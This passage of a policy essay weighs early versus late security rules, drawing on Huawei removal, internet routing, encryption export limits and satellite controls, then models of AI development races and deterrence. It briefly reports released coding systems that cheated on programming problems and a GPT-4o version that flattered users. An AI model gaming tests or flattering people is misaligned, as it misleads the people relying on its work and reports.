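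The money seems to have helped. Most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish, and by mid-June they had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the rest got extensions. About 35% of the carriers that reported to the FCC had trouble getting replacement equipment, and fewer cited bad weather, worker shortages or slow permits. One larger company, Level 3, has until May 2027 and will get back only about 30% of its estimated costs. The final bill is still unknown, since the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the FCC repaid the loan in September with spectrum auction proceeds. The public still paid, because that money would normally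 have gone to the Treasury.

Nobody can be sure that all the equipment is gone, either. In August 2026 a House investigation found that Chinese telecoms firms had kept footholds in American networks (DiMolfetta 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*). A provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment, and paid $11,000 to settle (Law360, *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*). The FCC moved to extend its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models only in June 2026, almost fourteen years after the committee's warning (Deng 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

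The programme's security benefits are harder to measure. No Western government has published clear proof that Beijing used Huawei equipment to attack a Western network. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, the group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. The victims included AT&T and Verizon, which had largely avoided Huawei. The hackers relied on stolen passwords and known flaws in Western equipment, and removing Chinese suppliers fixes neither problem. Supporters of removal can reply that a hostile supplier is more dangerous than an outside hacker because it routinely sends software updates to the network. That is a reasonable argument for spending a lot to avoid the risk, but governments can't use it to work out how much to spend.

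### The British and European bills

In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from the core of its 5G networks, where operators route traffic and manage customers' accounts, and capped the company's share of the rest at 35%. Six months later, after American sanctions had put Huawei's supply of chips in doubt, the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

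Vodafone had already told Parliament that it wanted at least five years to replace its Huawei equipment, and BT wanted as many as seven. BT's chief technology officer said that a three-year deadline "would literally mean blackouts" for customers, according to ITPro's *Vodafone, BT*. The government put the cost at about £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two years, and BT alone faced £500 million of extra spending, according to Fortune's *Vodafone Three merger could be the key* (2024). BT set out to replace equipment at 12,000 of its 18,000 sites. Data Center Dynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan* quotes a Vodafone executive who says such work slows everything else down, because a site can be off air for days while engineers swap the equipment and the money comes out of the same budget as new 5G coverage.

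BT missed the December 2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network (ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network*, 2024), although the law allowed fines of up to 10% of revenue or £100,000 a day (ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*). A BT executive has since told The Mainstream that Huawei is out of BT's 5G network. Other operators are still removing Huawei equipment, and Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, cites an analyst who blames the removal for poor service in London.

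The European Union waited longer. In January 2020 it gave its members recommended measures but let them decide what to do about Huawei. Some countries banned it and many did little. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 to give them until the end of 2026 to remove Huawei from the core of their networks and until 2029 to replace the software that manages the rest. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding 36-month deadline for all members, and governments have since asked for more flexibility, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

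Operators and the Commission disagree about the cost of replacing risky vendors' equipment in EU networks. A study that seven operators commissioned from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body, gives a central estimate of €35 billion. Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors* breaks this down into €16–22 billion for mobile networks, up to €5 billion for fixed lines and €9–12 billion for the links that carry traffic between them. The top of the range is roughly three times what the Commission has suggested, according to Huang's *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (2026). The operators have an obvious interest in a high estimate, and the Commission in a low one. The American experience is a reason to doubt the Commission's figure, since the first estimate there was little more than a third of what the FCC later approved.

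European phone networks still use Chinese equipment. Two of Austria's three big mobile operators object to a blanket ban on it, according to *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Drei expects a forced replacement to take several years and cost several hundred million euros. Magenta says that clear security requirements and certification would protect networks better than a ban based on the supplier's country of origin.

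Australia acted early. It barred Huawei from 5G in August 2018, before its operators had built their 5G networks, so they never had to remove Huawei equipment from them. But the ban may also have left the country with one fewer competitor. In January 2019 TPG, which was building Australia's fourth mobile network with Huawei equipment, abandoned the project and blamed the ban.

The telecoms case resembles AI most closely in hardware, where replacement means sending people to a site. Replacing a Chinese open-weight model is mostly a software job, and a company that runs one on its own servers needs no updates from the developer, so the developer has no routine access to its systems. But copies of these models are harder to find than telecoms equipment, because the FCC could ask carriers for a list of their base stations, while nobody keeps a list of the products that contain a downloaded model.

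### An internet without locks

The internet's designers gave other goals priority over security, though they never rejected it. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, David Clark (1988) listed, in order of importance, seven goals that he and his colleagues at American universities and the Pentagon's research agency had pursued. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed. Support for many kinds of service and many kinds of network came next, and making it easy to attach a computer was near the bottom. The word "security" does not appear. When Clark revisited the paper in 2013, he found this "somewhat odd" and could no longer quite reconstruct the mindset behind it. Around 2008, he had drawn up a list of requirements for a future internet that put security first.

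The original order of goals made sense at the time. The aim was to connect existing networks that belonged to different organisations, and every extra requirement gave those organisations a reason not to join. The best security tools were also unavailable. Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, has said that he worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency in the 1970s but could not share the cryptography with his other colleagues because it was secret. A stricter design might have been safer, or it might have lost to a less strict rival. Clark wrote that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different architecture.

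Two gaps from that period remain partly open, one of them in routing. Networks announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, which was trying to block YouTube at home, accidentally announced worldwide that it was the best route to YouTube, and the site became unreachable for about two hours. The remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network allowed to announce it. Other networks can then check each announcement against the record and drop the false ones.

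Regional registries began offering these records in 2011. By February 2026 they covered and confirmed 60.3% of routes under the older and still dominant address system, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026), a summary from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. But only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were behind networks that drop false routes. The second number matters more, because the records give no protection unless networks use them to drop false routes. Dropping lags behind publishing because publishing a record is easy and carries little risk, while a network that starts dropping routes may cut off its own paying customers by mistake, and much of the benefit goes to others.

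Coverage is still rising. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), which uses a different count, reports a record 67.43% of announced address blocks in June. The same article lists attacks that get past these checks, such as forging the path a route takes while leaving its origin correct. A newer type of record is meant to catch forged paths. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that these records covered 556 networks at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. More than 50,000 networks appear in the older type.

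The other gap is in the Domain Name System (DNS), which supplies the number of the right computer when someone types a bank's web address. In the original design, the user could not tell a true answer from a forged one. Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add a signature so that answers can be checked. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that after 20 years, 36% of lookups went through a system that checks signatures, but only 7% of domains had a working signature to check. CircleID points out that the industry tends to quote the higher figure, although the lower one reflects what domain owners have chosen to do.

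Those owners have had reason to hold back, because setting up a signature meant several manual steps with different companies, and a mistake could take the whole domain offline. In 2023, about 60% of Dutch domains had signatures, compared with 4.3% of .com domains. APNIC Labs attributes the Dutch figure to rewards for adoption, some of them financial.

One late repair to the internet, the spread of web encryption, went much better. In 2015 browsers loaded only about 40% of web pages over an encrypted connection. That year a non-profit project, Let's Encrypt, began giving websites free certificates and software that installed and renewed them automatically. Browsers later started to label unencrypted pages as insecure. By 2020 the encrypted share was above 80%, which shows that a security measure can spread quickly even when it starts late.

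The closest parallel to the internet in AI is shared standards that no single company controls. While one company still controls a standard, it can change it quickly. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools, in November 2024 without a standard way for a remote server to check who had permission to use it, and added one four months later. The same change would be much harder in ten years, with thousands of companies relying on the old version. The models themselves are a poor match for the internet, since a few developers build the most capable ones and a government can meet with all of them at once.

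### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

People who argue for early security often cite a rule of thumb from software engineering that has little evidence behind it, which is that a fault that costs $1 to fix in the design costs $100 to fix after release. If the rule always held, it would nearly settle the question of timing.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations for the claim that software problems get harder to fix the longer they are left, and found that almost all of them led to one engineer, Barry Boehm. His 1981 book drew on data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards. Many later "studies" turned out to be invented examples or repetitions of Boehm. The most popular version of the claim is attributed to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences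 Institute", but *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), from the programmer Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, reports that no such study exists. The notes in *Rubric* trace one set of the figures to a 1981 IBM training course. Software security firms still use the figures. Synopsys' *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase*, for example, cites the IBM institute to argue for early security work.

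Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each fault entered the software, when it was removed, and how many minutes the fix took. If the claim were true, a mistake made early would have taken many times longer to fix when found late. The median fix for a mistake made before development began took 10 minutes at the design stage and 11 minutes during final system tests. For mistakes in the requirements, the median rose from 13 minutes to 24. The largest increase was threefold, for planning mistakes that survived until programmers tested individual parts of the code, and it was the only increase distinguishable from random variation.

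These were mostly small projects, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All of them used the same disciplined method of tracking work, which may itself have made late faults easier to fix. The records also stop before delivery. That matters less for the original claim, because Boehm's large projects showed a hundredfold rise before delivery too, but it matters a great deal for security, where most of the burden comes after release. A programmer may fix a hole in 20 minutes, but millions of users then have to install the fix while attackers look for those who haven't.

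Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about the basic architecture of a large system, such as an aircraft carrier, may still be very expensive. Wayne reaches a similar view from other studies, in which the faults that took longest to fix tended to be design problems. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* dismisses claims of enormous cost increases as folklore. The defect evidence therefore supports early attention to architecture, which in AI would include how an agent gets access to a company's systems. It does not support a general multiplier for the cost of late fixes, and the hundredfold figure is a weak justification for an early AI rule because it failed its largest test.

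### Weak encryption for foreigners

For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies could sell it at home but needed the government's permission to export it, which in practice was easy to get only for products with short keys. The usual limits were 40 bits for the key that scrambles a message and 512 bits for the keys that two computers use to agree on it. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to everyone else.

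The United States limited exports of strong encryption to protect its intelligence agencies' access to foreign traffic. The agencies read a great deal of it, and delaying the worldwide adoption of strong encryption prolonged that access. The value of the access is secret, so outsiders can assess only the policy's drawbacks. The weaker encryption allowed for export could be broken. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using the idle time of about 120 workstations. Foreign buyers also had alternatives to American products. A 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

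Software continued to support the weak encryption modes after the rule ended. A browser and a website begin a secure connection by agreeing on which type of encryption to use, and website operators had enabled the export type so that foreign customers could connect. After 2000 nobody needed it, but old code tends to stay in software, and there was no requirement to remove it.

In March 2015 researchers in France, at Microsoft and at other institutions announced an attack they named FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a user and a website, such as a café's wireless router, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website would then send a 512-bit key. Browsers should have refused a key they hadn't requested, but a bug made several common ones accept it. The attacker could then break the key, which by 2015 took several hours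 and about $100 of rented computing, and read or change what passed between the browser and the website. More than a third of the servers with certificates that browsers trusted, including the one for the NSA's public website, would still supply the weak key.

Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a different export-grade method of agreeing on keys, and this time the flaw was in the protocol itself. Among the million most popular websites, about 8% of those with encryption were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable websites relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculation on that number, the team could break a connection in around a minute. The people at risk included Americans, whose encryption the original rule was never intended to weaken.

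Neither discovery led to a known disaster, and browser makers closed the holes within weeks. The demonstrable harm is therefore a decade and a half of exposure and a round of emergency repairs. Still, the case clearly shows the danger of rules that build a weakness into a product everybody shares. Washington asked companies to do this, and the weakness also affected people it was not meant for. An AI law that required developers to leave a way around their models' safeguards for police or spies would carry the same danger. A limit on selling fast chips to a rival is different, because a slower chip in Shanghai does not make a computer in Chicago easier to attack.

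### Satellites as munitions

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral, the satellite's maker, helped review what went wrong. A committee of Congress later concluded that this kind of help from Loral and its competitor Hughes had made Chinese rockets more reliable and might do the same for missiles. In response, Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites back onto the munitions list from March 1999.

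Concern about China prompted the rule, but it covered sales to every country. A company now needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite or many of its parts to a NATO ally, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. The French company Alcatel began to advertise satellites free of controlled American parts, and China launched one of them in 2007. China also developed its own satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela.

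Sources disagree on how much business the United States lost. In a 2006 article for *The Space Review*, Ryan Zelnio put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. Another widely repeated estimate has the share falling from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but that period begins four years before the rule. The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group, claimed that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 government survey, companies attributed only about $600 million a year in lost sales to the controls.

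Part of the disagreement comes from the market. Customers ordered only around 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. The rule also came just before the telecoms crash, and two of the most ambitious American satellite ventures, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt within three years of the rule. European companies were already improving. American firms probably lost real business because of the controls, but the most dramatic figures probably overstate the effect.

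The rule did stop American satellites from flying on Chinese rockets, which closed the channel that had worried Congress. But in 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that it was safe to remove most communications satellites from the munitions list, and in 2014 the government moved them to ordinary export controls while keeping the ban on exports to China. Congress could have limited the rule to China from the start. The change took fifteen years because Congress had written the wider rule into law, and officials could not narrow it until Congress changed the law.

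AI companies sell to far more customers than satellite makers do, and the best American chips may be harder for foreign buyers to replace than American satellite parts were for European engineers. The satellite comparison is most useful for rules that make business with allies slow and uncertain, because allies are the customers most free to buy elsewhere.

### What separated the rules that paid

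Timing explains less of this record than the argument for early action suggests. Web encryption and routing security both came late, but web encryption spread in five years, while routing security is still incomplete after fifteen. Australia's early ban on Huawei avoided a retrofit, but the encryption limits, which were in place before most people had heard of the web, left the web less secure.

Money better explains where security spread. It spread where the people who had to do the work also gained from it, or where someone paid them. Dutch domain owners signed their domains when they got a reward for it. American carriers completed 13 projects in the years before December 2025 and another 40 in the next six months, after full funding had arrived. Operators put off work such as dropping false routes, where one company bore the cost and others got the benefit. Protecting model weights has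 the same problem, so a government that wants strong protection will probably have to require it or pay for it.

The export limits on encryption made the product itself less secure, and different timing would not have fixed that. The satellite export rule was far broader than the danger, and buyers could turn to other suppliers. Neither rule had a proper process for undoing it. The US government lifted the encryption limits without asking anyone to remove the weak modes, and it kept the satellite rule long after the harm was clear. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct would have helped in both cases, and correcting a technical requirement has to include removing the old code.

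These cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of expensive removals and embarrassing flaws but rarely of equipment a country never bought. The large American carriers that avoided Huawei did not have to rebuild their networks, and nobody has worked out how much that saved them. An unbiased sample would probably make early rules look somewhat better than they do here, at least the narrow ones that kept out a risky supplier while other suppliers were still available.

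## Does racing make developers and states take more risk?

Phone companies put off security work because it cost them money and mostly helped other people. AI developers have a further reason to put it off, since a precaution that takes three months may let a rival finish first. Economists and political scientists have built models of this pressure. The models help show when a competitor will skip precautions, but they are too simple to predict how likely a real disaster is.

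### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

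A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

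s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or below, the leader chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

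The same lead can be dangerous or harmless, depending on how much the follower fears losing. A leading country could make the race safer by extending its lead or by making its victory less frightening to the follower, but a policy that does one may undo the other. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

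Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than shortcuts. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
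| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a little from a small cut in safety. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut. Knowing every team's capability is often the most dangerous case, but when enmity is low and skill matters less, it can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

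Adding teams usually raises the risk too. It can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot for winning. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that races are generally safer when rivals know each other's scores than when scores are private. In its model, a higher score improves a team's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. The harm from the close races outweighs the benefit only when small leads are nearly certain to decide the winner. The contrary result, that open information increases risk, depends on the extreme assumption that the team with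 the higher score always wins, however small the difference, so it is not a general reason for governments to worry about publishing test scores for frontier models.

Real AI development looks more like the second kind of race, since Kimi K2 Thinking outscored Grok 3 despite using far less training compute. In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the danger grows if losing teams can cause one too, because trailing teams take fewer precautions and every team is tempted to rely on the precautions of others.

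### When rivals wait and when they gamble

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but real competitors can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually come to understand a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

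How much risk the lagging state takes depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable it is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning anyway, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the opposite can happen between bitter rivals when the laggard is fairly close. The laggard then cuts corners on safety because that is its only good chance of winning, and it becomes more careful if it draws level. A lead of a few months over a hostile and capable rival may therefore be more dangerous than no lead.

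Making the technology safer can also increase the total danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard can decide to wait. A small safety improvement that brings the risk per attempt just below 17% would therefore increase the total danger, because the laggard would stop waiting, but a larger improvement would reduce it.

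The newest research is about when competitors might slow down without a government forcing them to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced of their AIs gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

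If racing side by side raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm, the firms would give up half of that growth by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge. The model's equations imply that, if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant, both firms do better by slowing down when that risk is above about 5%.

Each firm might still race, because it would gain customers at the other's expense. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can last, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so they may race at a level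 of risk that the public would not accept.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, indifference to the risk developers impose on others, and the contest to be first. This matters for policy because making developers pay for the harm they cause would address the indifference but not the contest. The paper also describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts resources from safety to speed.

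A leader can also try to bargain for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines an arrangement in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. If coming first is very valuable, whether such a pact can hold depends on the size of the gap between them.

### How people and companies behave

People often don't calculate as well as models of competition assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

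The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7 from a nine-round race, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Players still chose Unsafe frequently.

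The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people who disliked risk in general would play more safely than others. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

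The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That estimate is not statistically significant when the analysis leaves out the players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly higher with a larger lead. Because every player had a rival, the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody.

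*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on a similar game played by frontier language models. The models adopted more extreme strategies than people did, so a simulation with AI players is a poor substitute for one with humans.

Companies provide more realistic evidence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether faster development would be dangerous. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in the volume. In his paper, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also found that the companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas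 two years earlier a company might hold a model back for many months.

Brundage accepts that some of that change came from better testing methods, but argues that if this were the whole explanation, companies would also be fixing more of the faults they could have found before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and several companies released coding systems that still cheated on programming problems. This is fairly good evidence that commercial competition shortens testing, but weaker evidence about governments, which can keep a system out of service without losing customers.

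### Can a lead pay for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that a country could use part of its lead to improve safety by doing extra work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. This fits the basic model well, because a bigger lead (Δ) allows more safety (s). But the argument works only if the leader actually uses its lead for safety and the rival doesn't react to that lead in a way that makes the race more dangerous.

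Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligent AI would be properly aligned, and they do not assume that China would stand by. A monopoly might even help a would-be dictator inside the United States, which is a problem for an argument based on the danger of dictatorship elsewhere.

A country's lead also differs from a company's. If American models are four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, the United States could pause for roughly that long before losing its lead. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and the gaps between them are often shorter. A company that paused alone for six months could lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The United States can use its lead to improve safety only if the American companies slow down together, which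 would probably take a rule or an agreement.

### How much would the loser lose?

Competitors have the most reason to fear losing if the winner could dominate them permanently. In his paper for the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country that kind of power over a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A richer or cleverer enemy would still have to be sure of destroying or stopping nearly all of those weapons.

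Fearon thinks that even a superintelligent system would struggle to provide that certainty. To disarm its enemy in a first strike, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea.

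This argument depends on the weaker state keeping up its countermeasures and on AI staying within certain limits. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he finds the idea fanciful. He also concedes that AI could help a country take territory its opponent considers less than vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He is more worried that AI would help terrorists build biological weapons and propagandists divide societies.

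If Fearon is right, governments have much less reason to accept a high risk of disaster to avoid coming second. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders may race anyway if they don't believe Fearon. Rendall and colleagues dispute part of Fearon's argument. He doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

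### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues the opposite of Brundage in the same volume. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and tend to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress that others could see would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions, which might prevent some misunderstandings.

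Kreps and Armstrong's group seem to disagree about whether ignorance is dangerous because they have different dangers in mind. Ignorance can make a developer less likely to rush out an unsafe system while making a government more likely to misread a rival's intentions. A policy on openness has to consider both effects.

Kreps's argument depends on the race being visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments and competing companies could follow progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing used. She accepts that a country might prefer secrecy, since disclosing its progress may put it at a disadvantage if its rival does not do the same. Racing strengthens the incentive for secrecy, because a competitor has more to gain from hiding a breakthrough when the race is close.

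She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short even without hurrying, so hurrying would gain less, and developers would have even less time to make their systems safe. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, because tracking computing power and energy use, as she proposes, would also reduce uncertainty in a slower race.

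### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could restrain the race. If one country appeared close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or by destroying data centres. Each country would expect this and so would have little reason to try to build one. They too are worried about racing, and fear that officials could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

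For this kind of deterrence to work, each country must be able to see roughly how far the other has got and to do lasting damage to its project. The threat must also be believable, and an attack must not start a larger war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, although they think leaders might take that risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would not make the threat.

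Mueller's paper in the RAND collection discusses how to prevent the same attacks. A country can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that an attack seems unnecessary. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent to quiet sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it or even that it happened. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American research. It could let American companies go first, steal what they learn, and try to make better use of it.

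Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the early security rules that governments have most reason to adopt. Stronger protection for data centres and model weights keeps out thieves, but it also weakens a rival's threat of sabotage. A government that wanted to rely on such threats would have to leave its own AI industry exposed to them.

Fudenberg and Koh describe a milder threat that doesn't involve sabotage. Each side slows down because it expects the other to resume racing if it doesn't. This works only if both sides consider the risk of disaster serious and can detect cheating soon enough, but an error would be much less likely to start a war.

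### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues make the broadest case against racing. They argue that a country that races might be overtaken or provoke a war, or that someone might build an AI nobody can control. The United States could therefore lose by racing even if it never fell behind China.

An AI race could make war more likely even if AI doesn't make a first strike possible. Governments can't count an opponent's AI the way they count missiles, and tests of AI capabilities are often unreliable, so two countries could both expect to win a conflict. Military AI would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so a race for computing power would add to a dispute over the island that could already lead to war.

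Racing makes loss of control more likely by reducing the time for alignment research and taking people and money away from it. With many developers, the least cautious one may also determine the outcome for everyone. The probability of losing control remains very uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but a survey of opinion cannot establish the actual probability.

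The case for restraint is weakest where it depends on what China would do. If China is not racing for superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe, American restraint could prevent a race from starting. If China would race regardless, restraint would make the United States more likely to fall behind without protecting it from an uncontrollable Chinese system. In that case, China would need to be able to observe and copy an American slowdown, or Washington would need to be able to reverse it.

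One of their proposals, that countries share methods for keeping AI under control, does not depend on the answer. They reason that no government gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues warn that a small improvement in safety can persuade a state to deploy something it would otherwise have held back. But they find this less likely between bitter rivals, who often deploy dangerous technology anyway, so those states may benefit most from sharing safety methods.

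## How has competition with China shaped American AI rules?

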